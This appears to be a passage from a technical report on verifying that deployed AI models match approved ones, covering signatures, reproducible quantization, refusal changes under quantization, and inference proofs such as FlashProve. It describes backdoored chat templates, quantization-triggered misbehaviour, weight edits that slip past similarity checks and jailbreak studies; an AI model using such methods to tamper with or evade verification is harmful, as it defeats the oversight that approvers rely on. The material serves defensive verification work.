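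Almost all of those extra 20 minutes were spent reading the disk. The hashing pass ran at about 118 megabytes per second, close to the limit of the test machine's disk and far below the speed at which a processor can hash. The downloaded model didn't fit in the machine's 32 gigabytes of memory, so the machine had to read it all again from disk. For a 14-gigabyte model, a separate pass added only 7%. Faster disks would reduce the extra time, but hashing during the download avoids it on any disk. Kliukovkin proposed the feature and tested it on only one machine, but has published the data and test software.

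A server that loads a stored copy of a model can't hash it during a download, so the check adds to the loading time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) warn in *Sentry* that slow checks could force users to choose between speed and security. They report that GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. Hashing is slow partly because standard hash functions process a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before.

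Their system, Sentry, moves the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, Sentry splits them into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at the same time. It then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, repeating until one digest remains. Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor with SHA-3, a newer hash function, but between 1.1 and 30 times as fast with SHA-256, because ordinary processors have special instructions for SHA-256.

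Sentry also checks the weights in GPU memory, where the model will use them, so nobody can swap the file after it is checked but before it is loaded. It has two drawbacks for release approvals. The digest of a tree of blocks differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same file, so the publisher or reviewer must have signed a digest computed Sentry's way. The weights in GPU memory also don't include the chat template, tokenizer or configuration file, which would need a separate check. Gan and Ghodsi tested Sentry on models no larger than GPT2-XL, whereas a model the size of Kimi K3 would be spread over many GPUs.

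### A publisher's signature and a reviewer's approval

One of NVIDIA's examples of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta developed and NVIDIA lists in its catalogue. Users verify the files with NVIDIA's certificate, so the signature shows that NVIDIA published them. It doesn't show that Meta did, or that anyone at either company reviewed them for a particular use. Similarly, a signature on a quantized copy proves who published the copy, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that it doesn't prove the copy derives from the original weights.

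A publisher's signature shows only that the publisher released a model's exact bytes, so a reviewer's approval needs a separate attestation. Suppose a hospital's review board wants to approve heron-chat for drafting letters. It verifies the publisher's signature, then uses a command described in *model transparency* to compute one digest for the whole folder, say e55a…1f93. After testing the model, the board signs an attestation that it approves the bytes with that digest, giving the permitted use, the date and the tests it relied on.

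Everyone who computes the folder's digest has to exclude the same files. If the board excludes the licence file and the hospital's promotion gate includes it, they will get different digests for identical folders, and the gate will reject an approved model.

The approval should also stay outside the publisher's signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean considers a model whose attestations are all added to one file. If the publisher's signature covered that file, adding the board's approval would change the file's digest and break the signature. Separate attestations avoid this and let other parties add a security scan or a second approval months later. An attacker could delete a separate attestation, but a gate that requires an approval would then refuse the model.

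Strict verification treats an approval saved in the model's folder as an unexpected file. In December 2025, Ralphbean proposed a fix, *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, which would make the OMS software ignore attestation files by default. In April 2026 the change was still a draft, waiting for a more general plan for exclusions. Until that plan is settled, it is simplest to store approvals elsewhere and look them up by digest.

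The hospital's gate could then treat different versions of heron-chat as follows.

| Files offered to the gate | Publisher's signature | Board's approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved release | Valid | Valid | Admit |
| A newer release that the board hasn't seen | Valid | None | Refuse |
| The approved release with an edited template | Fails | None for this digest | Refuse |
| A release whose approval the board has withdrawn | Valid | Signature still valid | Refuse, if the gate knows of the withdrawal |

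Requiring both the publisher's signature and the board's approval at the gate is worthwhile because an attacker would then have to deceive or break into two organisations. The approval alone could be enough, since it names a digest and the board checked the publisher's signature before testing.

### Stolen keys and withdrawn approvals

Someone who steals a publisher's private key can sign altered models until users stop trusting the key. Cancelling the key also affects the publisher's genuine signatures, because users can't tell them from the thief's without independent evidence of when each was made. The publisher may therefore have to sign all its models again with a new key.

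Sigstore reduces this risk because each certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. Users can still verify the signature years later, since a public log shows that the signer made it while the certificate was valid. But a thief who takes over the signer's account can obtain new certificates. Sigstore publishes every certificate it issues in a second public log, so a publisher that watches this log can spot one it never requested. The thief's signature will still verify, so the publisher has to tell users which digests to reject.

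Withdrawing an approval is harder than giving one, because the signature on the old attestation still verifies. The board could sign a second statement cancelling the approval, but an attacker who controls the storage could hide that statement and leave only the approval. One remedy is to make approvals expire unless the board renews them. An approval then lapses without any further message from the board, but a dangerous model could remain approved until the expiry date.

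A list of withdrawn digests can take effect sooner. The board should sign and date the list so that the gate can reject an old copy. Otherwise, an attacker could keep supplying last month's list. If the gate accepts only lists from the past day, it will also refuse to start any server once the list has been unavailable for more than a day. The hospital has to decide whether this is acceptable or whether a named person may override it. Kliukovkin's proposal for KServe leaves open how recent a signature or version must be.

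Both remedies work only when the gate runs. If heron-chat was already running when the model was withdrawn, the signature, the expiry date and the list will not stop it. The hospital therefore needs a record of which servers loaded e55a…1f93 and someone with the authority to shut them down.

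## Rebuilt files: quantized copies of an approved model

The hospital's gate identifies heron-chat by the digest of its folder, e55a…1f93. A doctor who wants to run the model on a laptop would probably download a smaller copy that a third party made by quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision. The copy's digest doesn't match any digest in the approval, so the gate would block it. Someone without a gate couldn't tell from the digest whether it was a faithful copy of heron-chat or a different model.

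The number of people who run such copies is hard to measure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only 4% of Hugging Face downloads to quantized models, but many people get their copies elsewhere. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet scan that found 155,423 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for running models locally that has its own library of quantized files. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

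### How a GGUF copy is made

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, the open-source program that Ollama uses to run models. A GGUF file usually packs the weights, tokenizer, chat template and settings together, so a single digest can cover most of the release set.

Weights usually start as 16-bit numbers. A 4-bit copy stores each weight as one of sixteen codes and takes roughly a quarter of the space. The quantizer, the program that makes the copy, divides the weights into blocks and gives each block a scale. To recover a weight, the software multiplies its code by its block's scale.

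Suppose a block holds the weights 0.11, −0.34 and 0.72. With a scale of 0.1, the nearest codes are 1, −3 and 7, which decode to 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7. With a scale of 0.105, the codes are the same but decode to 0.105, −0.315 and 0.735, all closer to the originals. The quantizer searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error. Real blocks are larger, and many also store a minimum value.

The bytes of the finished file depend on five inputs.

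| Input | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Source weights, usually in a full-precision GGUF file | The numbers that the quantizer rounds |
| Recipe | The precision of each tensor (a table of weights for one part of the network) |
| Calibration file, which is optional | Which rounding errors the quantizer tries hardest to avoid |
| Build environment: the quantizer's release, the compiler and its settings, and the processor type | How the arithmetic rounds in close cases |
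| Tokenizer, chat template and other settings | How the copy converts text and conversations into tokens |

A label such as Q4_K_M describes a mix of precisions, mostly around 4 bits, so two files with the same label can use different mixes. A calibration file, also called an importance matrix, records which weights most affect the model's calculations when it is run on sample text.

The build environment matters because some processors can compute a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The two results can differ in the last digit. When two scales are almost equally good, that difference can change which one the quantizer picks, and therefore the bytes it writes.

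Conversion can also damage the tokenizer. In 2024 llama.cpp's maintainers found that many older GGUF files lacked a setting for how to split text before turning it into tokens, and that the fallback was nearly always wrong. Two years later, Patodiya found that 26 of 305 files in Ollama's official library still lacked this setting.

### What publishers disclose

Liu and Tsai measured how many popular copies an outsider could re-derive by repeating the conversion from the stated inputs and getting the same bytes. In August 2026 they took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They examined one file from each, choosing the Q4_K_M file where there was one.

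A quantized copy passed only if its publisher made the source weights and any calibration file available and recorded both the quantizer's version and the build environment. None of the 198 copies passed. For 148 of them, only the record of the version and environment was missing. This count includes copies whose full-precision weights were available from the original developer's repository but not from the copy's own. Excluding those copies reduces the count to 111.

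The result of 0 out of 198 measures disclosure and doesn't mean the files are impossible to reproduce. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no publisher could have passed on the file's contents alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched all 198 model cards (the descriptions that publishers write). Nineteen gave the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the rounding setting. For 44 of the files, most of them in simpler formats, it hasn't been established that the environment affects the bytes. Liu and Tsai reproduced at least three of the 198 files by trying likely environments until the digests matched. They did not try this on every repository, so the number that could be reproduced this way is unknown.

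### Rebuilding Qwen3.5-0.8B

For a trial, Liu and Tsai chose four repositories by bartowski, a Hugging Face user who discloses more than most. Each repository included the full-precision file and the calibration file, and its card named the llama.cpp release. They tried to re-derive a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each repository, then checked the results against the published files by comparing the SHA-256 digest of every tensor. With only the information on the card, one of the eight files matched. With the recipe and the right rounding setting, seven of the eight matched on x86, the type of processor in most PCs.

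One of the four models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, is a small Alibaba model with 335 tensors. Liu and Tsai took bartowski's source and calibration files, installed the release named on the card and asked for the standard Q4_K_M mix. On x86, 260 tensors matched. The other 75 didn't because bartowski had changed the mix, leaving some tensors at 32 bits and storing others at about 5, 6 or 8 bits. The card gave only the label "Q4_K_M", but the header of a GGUF file lists the precision of each tensor. When Liu and Tsai copied these settings and ran the conversion again, all 335 tensors matched.

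They repeated the test on an Apple computer with an Arm processor, which by default rounds once where the x86 build rounds twice. A compiler setting turns this off.

| Build | Tensors matching with the card's information | Tensors matching with the recipe added |
|---|---|---|
| x86 | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Arm, default setting | 140 of 335 | 193 of 335 |
| Arm, single rounding turned off | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |

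Someone who tried this on a Mac with the default setting could have used all the correct inputs and still concluded that 142 tensors were suspicious.

The method also worked for all 23 quantized versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B that bartowski had published, and for a 4-bit copy of one of IBM's Granite models. It failed for the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Bartowski had made that file with an older release of llama.cpp, which tailored its arithmetic to the machine that compiled it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. On Arm, two of the 8-bit files also failed the bit-for-bit test, each because of a single tensor in which the software had stored blocks of zeros using different codes, even though the values were identical.

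Liu and Tsai could not recreate the calibration file. Using the stated release, they ran Qwen3.5-0.8B on the same sample text, which they confirmed by its digest. The new file had the right structure, but none of its 186 sets of values matched exactly. The values typically differed by about 0.005%, yet using the new file changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the finished copy. A publisher therefore has to release the calibration file it used, because the sample text isn't enough to recreate it.

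Turning off single rounding barely changed the quality of a quantized model in a test by Liu and Tsai. They made a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with each setting and measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token in a text (lower is better). Perplexity was 10.744 with single rounding and 10.750 without it, a 0.06% difference that could easily be chance. They tested only one model, format and text. A developer proposed in July 2026 that llama.cpp turn single rounding off for everyone, but the project had not adopted the change by September.

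Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors in these tests because the quantizer writes the calibration file's path on the maker's computer into the rest of the file, which would change a digest of the whole file. That part also contains the chat template, so a copy could match on all 335 tensors and still have a backdoored template like the ones Fogel and colleagues built. The verifier therefore has to compare the template and tokenizer with the approved ones separately.

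### Why a near match isn't enough

If a verifier can't reproduce the build environment, it could accept a copy that differs only slightly from the rebuilt one, but a statistical check that allows such differences must also allow some tampering. Liu and Tsai tested how much. Without tampering, conversions on different machines changed about 0.2% of the weights in a 4-bit copy, mostly by tiny amounts. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could make about two million small, randomly placed edits without exceeding the check's limit.

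An attacker who chooses the weights carefully needs far fewer edits. Liu and Tsai made changes to the weights for a single token, each too small for the check to detect, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack didn't work on every prompt they tried, but it shows that a nearly identical file can give different answers.

Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve this either. If an attacker alters m of a file's N blocks and the verifier re-derives k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is at least 1 − e^(−km/N). A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks in this calculation. To have a 95% chance of catching 100 altered blocks, the verifier would have to check about 810,000 blocks. With only one altered block, that rises to 95% of the file. Rebuilding the whole file and comparing digests is simpler, but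 it works only when honest rebuilds all give the same bytes.

### A signed record of the conversion

A converter's signature doesn't prove that a quantized copy was made from the approved weights, because a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored copy. Liu and Tsai therefore propose that the converter sign a manifest of every input, so anyone can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

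Suppose a converter makes a 4-bit copy of heron-chat. A full manifest for it might contain these entries, again with fictitious digests.

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Finished copy | heron-chat-Q4_K_M.gguf, 6ad3…f027 |
| Approved release | Manifest e55a…1f93 |
| Source weights | weights.safetensors, 4be1…09d7 |
| Full-precision GGUF file | c81f…2ea4, with the converter's release |
| Recipe | The precision of every tensor |
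| Calibration file | 35d9…a60b |
| Build environment | llama.cpp release, compiler version, processor type, single rounding off |
| Configuration and chat template | a07c…5e12 and 91f3…c8aa |

The manifest needs an entry for the full-precision GGUF file because converters first turn the developer's checkpoint into GGUF and then quantize it. Liu and Tsai repeated that first step for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and got a file identical to the published one. A newer version of the conversion program produced the same tensors but different metadata, so the manifest should also name which release of the program was used.

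Independent rebuilders could then repeat the conversion and publish signed results in an append-only log, much as outsiders check reproducible builds of ordinary software. Users would only have to look up the result. An open-source tool, ggufpacker, already packages the inputs and checks that a copy comes out the same on different machines. SLSA's provenance format can also record the calibration file and the build settings, but none of the signing or attestation standards Liu and Tsai examined requires them.

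The manifest fixes the inputs but doesn't show that they are harmless. For example, it identifies the calibration file, but the converter could have chosen one that makes the copy worse in a particular way. Quantized copies made on graphics processors may not be reproducible, in which case users would have to rely on an attestation from whoever ran the conversion.

An organisation that already keeps a mirror of the approved model can avoid much of this by quantizing the model itself. It knows which files it used and can record the settings as it goes, so it doesn't have to reconstruct someone else's process, though it still has to trust its own quantizer.

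### Similarity tests

Many copies come with too little information to re-derive them, but a user can at least test whether such a copy is related to the approved model. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit first compares the two models' configurations. If that comparison is inconclusive, it compares the weights in five ways, including the sizes of the numbers that represent each token, the geometric relationships between them, and the values in matching layers. It combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. Cisco leaves the tokenizer out of the score because unrelated models often share one.

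Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and counted a score above 0.70 as a sign of common origin. The kit classified 107 pairs (96.4%) correctly and recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from twelve layers to four. However, Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports a precision of 98.1%, which implies that one error was a false match between unrelated models, and extreme changes don't easily explain such a match.

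The kit can't identify an approved release because it matches models even after fine-tuning or quantization. The official heron-chat, a faithful 4-bit copy and a version that someone had fine-tuned to leak passwords should all score as relatives. Liu and Tsai's edits to one token's weights would probably change the score very little. Cisco's page for the package, *Model provenance detection and family identification toolkit*, accurately describes its purpose as identifying families.

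A low score is more useful to an approver. If a file labelled as a quantized copy of heron-chat is unrelated to it, nobody should run it under heron-chat's approval. The kit can also reveal a relationship that a publisher hasn't disclosed. Cisco's example is Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor built partly on one of Moonshot's Kimi models.

### Exact copies that don't work

Even an exact re-derivation doesn't show that the copy works. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library by having them write short programs. Six of the files solved none of the 164 tasks, and a seventh solved at most six. All seven produced text at normal speed without crashing or reporting an error.

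Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights, and every tensor matched, so the failures came from the quantization recipe rather than from file corruption. All seven stored models of no more than four billion parameters at roughly 2 or 3 bits per weight, and the five rebuilt ones had been made without a calibration file. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding a calibration file and changing nothing else raised the score at three levels of precision from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B worked without one, so the recipe alone doesn't predict which copies will fail.

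Rebuilding the files was still worthwhile because it identified the cause. An earlier version of Patodiya's study had wrongly reported the broken files as defective conversions after comparing them with copies made by a different recipe. A fifteen-task screen, which takes about 30 seconds per file, was enough to flag all seven broken files. Patodiya sampled 66 of the files that passed and found none broken.

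### Do safety test results carry over?

A copy that writes good code may still answer harmful requests that the original refused. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in several formats. In nine copies, the usual measures of quality stayed steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points. A tenth copy nearly met the same criteria. An organisation that checked only their quality might have approved all of these copies.

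The results varied widely by format. AWQ and GPTQ are two methods that use calibration data to make 4-bit copies, mainly for graphics processors.

| Format | Copies tested | Steady quality but fewer refusals | Largest change in refusals, by AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF at 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF at 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF at 3 bits (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
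| GGUF at 2 bits (Q2_K) | 6 | 2, one of them borderline | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The largest fall was 68 points by Kadadekar's main measure, but the AI judge recorded no change above 57 points, so the size of the effect depends on how refusals are counted. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) examined this problem in eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. A common way to count refusals is to search each reply for phrases such as "I can't". This method found only a third of the refusals in a sample that two people had labelled by hand, though the sample deliberately included some known failures. One reason was that some models wrote the apostrophe with a different character.

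Using an improved search, Abbas and colleagues found that refusals fell by 4.7 points in the 4-bit copies. The figures corrected with the human labels showed a 3.6-point drop in refusals and a 2.6-point rise in harmful answers. The average effect is real but fairly small, and models differed widely. The improved search showed refusals falling by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B but barely changing in several other models.

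Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave the same 400 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) to Llama-3.2-3B and a 4-bit copy. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the copy with 34.8%. Of the 67 prompts on which they differed, only the original complied with 54 and only the copy with 13, a split far too lopsided to be chance. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

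The 4-bit copy of another model, Qwen2.5-3B, changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the copy continued with harmful content more often than the original. The rise was 6 points when scored by an AI judge and 19 points, with a wide margin of error, according to Kaya's own labels. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

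Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Copies with random or shuffled errors shifted in both directions, and their average shift was close to zero, so the changes came from the specific rounding errors. With its real rounding errors halved, Llama was still 5.8 points less likely to comply, although a standard test of text prediction showed almost no difference. Kaya's Q4_K_M copies of Llama and Qwen2.5-3B, made with llama.cpp, showed no significant shift, consistent with Kadadekar's results for that format.

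So the precision of a copy is a poor guide to whether test results carry over. In these studies, 8-bit copies look fairly safe and 2-bit copies look risky, but 4-bit copies of the same model can differ from one another. Almost all the evidence comes from small models, and larger ones might tolerate quantization better or worse. An approval should name the digest of each tested copy, because an approval for "any 4-bit copy of heron-chat" would cover files that behave differently.

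The test doesn't have to repeat the whole original review. Kaya gives the same prompts to the original and the copy and checks whether the answers that differ change mostly in one direction. It helps to include an 8-bit copy for comparison. In one of Kaya's tests, 8-bit copies changed the outcome on 3% to 10% of prompts while the overall rates stayed about the same, so a few changed answers don't show that a copy is less safe. For heron-chat, the board could sign an attestation for 6ad3…f027 that names the original release, the conversion manifest and the results of this comparison.

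Re-derivation can't replace this test, partly because an attacker can prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly once somebody quantizes it. *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 study cited by Liu and Tsai, demonstrated this attack on GGUF files. The attack doesn't tamper with the conversion, so everyone who rebuilds the file would get the same harmful copy and report a match, and only a test of that copy could reveal the problem.

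The copy's digest doesn't fix the precision of the key-value cache, where a server stores intermediate results for text the model has already read so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The server can quantize this cache too, to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports the effect on refusals of 320 harmful requests. With a 4-bit cache, DeepSeek-7B refused 49.7% of them, close to its usual 51.9%, but with a 2-bit cache it refused only 16.6%. Gemma-2-9B stayed near 72% down to 3 bits, then fell to 13.4% at 2 bits. These drops happened without any change to a model file, so an approval should also state the lowest cache precision that the reviewers tested.

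## Whether the model tested is the model released or served

Kaya could compare a quantized model with its original because the files for both were available. People who rely on a published test score, or who use a model over the internet, often can't get the files that were tested or the files being served. In April 2025 Meta released one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model but advertised a leaderboard score from a different version.

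### Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard

The leaderboard was LMArena, since renamed Arena, a website where people read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta's launch announcement gave Maverick a score of 1417, and *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ranks it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental earned this score, but Meta released the weights of Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct for download.

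Meta and LMArena agree on how the ranked experimental version differed from the public one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. According to AI News, Meta described it as "optimized for conversationality". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version's answers in these comparisons were longer and more engaging than the public version's. Users had already noticed that the public version lacked the experimental version's emoji.

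LMArena then ranked the published weights, which first appeared in 32nd place. AI News lists the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among those that ranked above them.

Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had correctly labelled this one "Experimental". But the leaderboard gave readers no indication that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

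LMArena promised new rules. Under the edition dated September 2025 (LMArena (2025)), it marks a score as preliminary if people voted on the model before its release, until enough new votes come in afterwards. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require developers who want a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release. Arena removes the model if it finds a difference. The rules don't require a digest, define "identical" or explain how Arena would find a difference.

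They also allow private testing to continue. In an article reposted on the Nexa mailing list, researchers counted as many as 27 Meta models in private tests on the site in the month before Llama 4's release. They saw no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one the public could use. The site replied that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. That had not been true for Maverick, because the site relied on Meta to tell it which version was being released.

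### What a published digest would have shown

If Meta had published the digest of the experimental version's manifest beside its score, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have found the mismatch on launch day, without reading 2,000 conversations or checking how often the model used emoji.

The mismatch alone would not have shown how differently the two versions behaved. Matching weights would not have shown that they behaved alike either, because LMArena's 2025 rules let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), and two services running the same weights with different system prompts can answer in quite different styles.

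A tester also can't verify a digest when the developer runs the model on its own servers and the tester sees only its replies. A dishonest developer could publish the digest of the public version and serve testers the flattering one. Meta probably wouldn't have done this here, since it labelled the version honestly, and a rule requiring a digest might well have been enough.

For open-weight models, a better remedy is to test the public files. A leaderboard can download a release at a fixed commit, run it on its own machines and publish the commit with the score. It has to collect new votes, at least 1,000 under Arena's rules, so the score appears some time after the launch. A private model's score, like the laboratories' results on earlier snapshots, still depends on the developer's account of what was tested.

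### Comparing a host's replies with the known weights

Most people who use a large open-weight model send requests to a hosting company, which may have quantized the model, changed its template or replaced it with a cheaper one. Users can't hash the files on the company's server, but anyone with the published weights can run them elsewhere and compare the replies with the company's.

Single replies are of little use for this, because the random choice of tokens makes the same model answer the same prompt differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2025), therefore compare whole collections of replies. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy, then scores how similar the replies are, for instance by counting the positions at which two replies have the same character. The test statistic is

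D = S(trusted, trusted) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(trusted, host)

where S is the average similarity between replies from the two sources named. Suppose the trusted copy's replies have an average similarity of 0.62 to one another, the host's have 0.60, and the similarity across the two groups is only 0.45. D is then 0.32, whereas two identical models should give a value near zero. To see whether 0.32 could be luck, the tester mixes all the replies together, splits them at random and recomputes D many times. If random splits almost never give a value that large, the host is probably not serving the same model in the same way.

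With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercially hosted copies of four Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's weights.

The test shows that something differs, but not why. An accidental fault in the chat template, like Kimi K2's in vLLM, could produce the same result, so that number isn't a count of dishonest companies.

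The test also works poorly when a host replaces the model for only some requests. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites work by Cai and colleagues (2025) in which the test failed when 20% of requests or fewer were affected. A host that recognised the test prompts could also send them to the genuine model. An approver can make the test harder to recognise by drawing the prompts from ordinary traffic and repeating the test at unannounced times.

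Hosts that cooperate can supply better evidence. A running model produces activations, the intermediate numbers between its layers, and a host can save a compressed sample of them with each reply. A checker with the same weights processes the same text and compares the results with the sample. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, and in its experiments it detected changes to precision, among other alterations, with no false alarms or misses. A related method, DiFR, could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly after two output tokens, according to the abstract published by MATS, a research training programme.

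These checks tolerate small numerical differences between graphics processors, so they can be used on ordinary services. But the checker needs the weights and the full text that the model received, including any hidden system prompt. A company checking its own host of an open-weight model can get these, but a customer of a closed model can't.

### How FlashProve works

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that lets a user check which model produced a reply without having the weights. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built the prototype with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, this time using a third party's 4-bit copy. Help Net Security gives these figures for a machine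 with one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre processor.

1. Commit. The host processes the weights once, in about 39 minutes, and publishes a commitment of 6.5 MB. Like a digest, the commitment fixes the weights, and the host can't later use other weights and still produce valid proofs.
2. Answer. The host receives a prompt and returns a reply.
3. Prove. The host repeats the calculation in a form suited to proving and produces a proof of 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens. It gets through about 110 tokens a second, so each such request takes around nine seconds of the processor's time.
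4. Verify. The user's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. This takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and needs no graphics processor.

A proof this small can cover a model with 400 billion parameters because the checker looks at only a few places in the calculation. The host writes the intermediate numbers into long lists, and each step of the calculation becomes an equation those numbers must satisfy. The host treats each list as points on a polynomial curve and extends the curve to many more points. Two different curves of this kind can cross at only a limited number of points, so a single false number makes the equations fail at most of the extended points. If they failed at three quarters of the points, 20 random checks would all miss the error about once in a trillion attempts. The host must commit to its lists with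 a tree of hashes before it learns which points the checker will examine, so it can't correct only those points.

The proof is also zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim, but it does not hide the model's architecture. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak something about the weights, a risk this version does not address, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

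The team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean that is guaranteed to accept only what the security theorem covers. The fast C++ verifier that people would normally use has no such guarantee, though the two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

### What a FlashProve proof covers

Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, where the last digits of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Because exact proofs require exact results, FlashProve converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and proves the converted model's calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that the converted model's top-ranked next token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

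Small differences at each token add up over a reply. If two versions disagreed independently at 6.8% of positions, they would agree on all of a 100-token reply less than once in a thousand times. This helps explain why none of the 192 ordinary replies in Anthropic's test matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position, as Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An honest host that kept its normal serving software could therefore fail the strict check. FlashProve has a looser setting that allows some departures from the first choice, but passing it doesn't establish how the host generated the text.

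By default, a proof checks only the token that follows the 1,024-token window. Checking every token of a reply is optional and made no measurable difference to speed. Users need to know which setting the host chose, because a proof for one token doesn't authenticate the others. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, which most chat services use, and a reply that the host cut short still passes the check. The protocol doesn't support hidden system prompts, because the user has to know the model's full input to check the proof.

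Speed is the main obstacle to using FlashProve on every request. Per processor, it took about 72 times as long as vLLM running the same model on eight H100s, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. Song points out that the comparison is with prompt processing, when a server reads its input. Writing a token takes longer than reading one, so the multiple would probably be lower for a service that mostly writes. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which according to Infobae took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens for the same model.

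A host could reduce the computation needed by proving only a sample of requests. At 72 times the computation, proving 1% of requests would add roughly 72% to the work of reading prompts, which is still a lot but no longer absurd. The customer or an auditor would have to choose the sample after the host had replied. Otherwise, the host could use the approved model only for the sampled requests.

There are no current plans to deploy FlashProve at Anthropic or other laboratories, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch article. Ticong adds that the project's page describes it as an unmaintained research artifact.

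### Naming the commitment in the approval

Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they tested is the one being offered, and that regulators could use it to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. For both uses, the approval must name the commitment that the proofs are checked against. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples uses heron-chat through a hosting company. The hospital's board approved the files with manifest digest e55a…1f93, and the host supplies proofs that verify against a commitment, 5c90…ab3e. The proofs are valid, but nothing connects the commitment to the approved digest, so the host could have committed to any model.

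Someone the hospital trusts would have to connect the two values by converting the approved files to the whole-number version, watching or repeating the commitment, and signing an attestation that names both values. The board should also test the whole-number version before approving it, as it would any other quantized copy.

The commitment also covers only about 16 million requests, after which the host has to make a new one. A service that proved a million requests a day would need a new commitment about every 16 days, and each would need its own link to the approved files. Otherwise, the host could easily change the model during a routine change of commitment.

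Solberg's system, Sable, avoids this problem for open-weight models. Its commitment is an ordinary tree of hashes that anyone can recompute from the public weights, and it never expires. FlashProve has to hide the weights, which requires secret random numbers, so an outsider with the same files would get a different commitment.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
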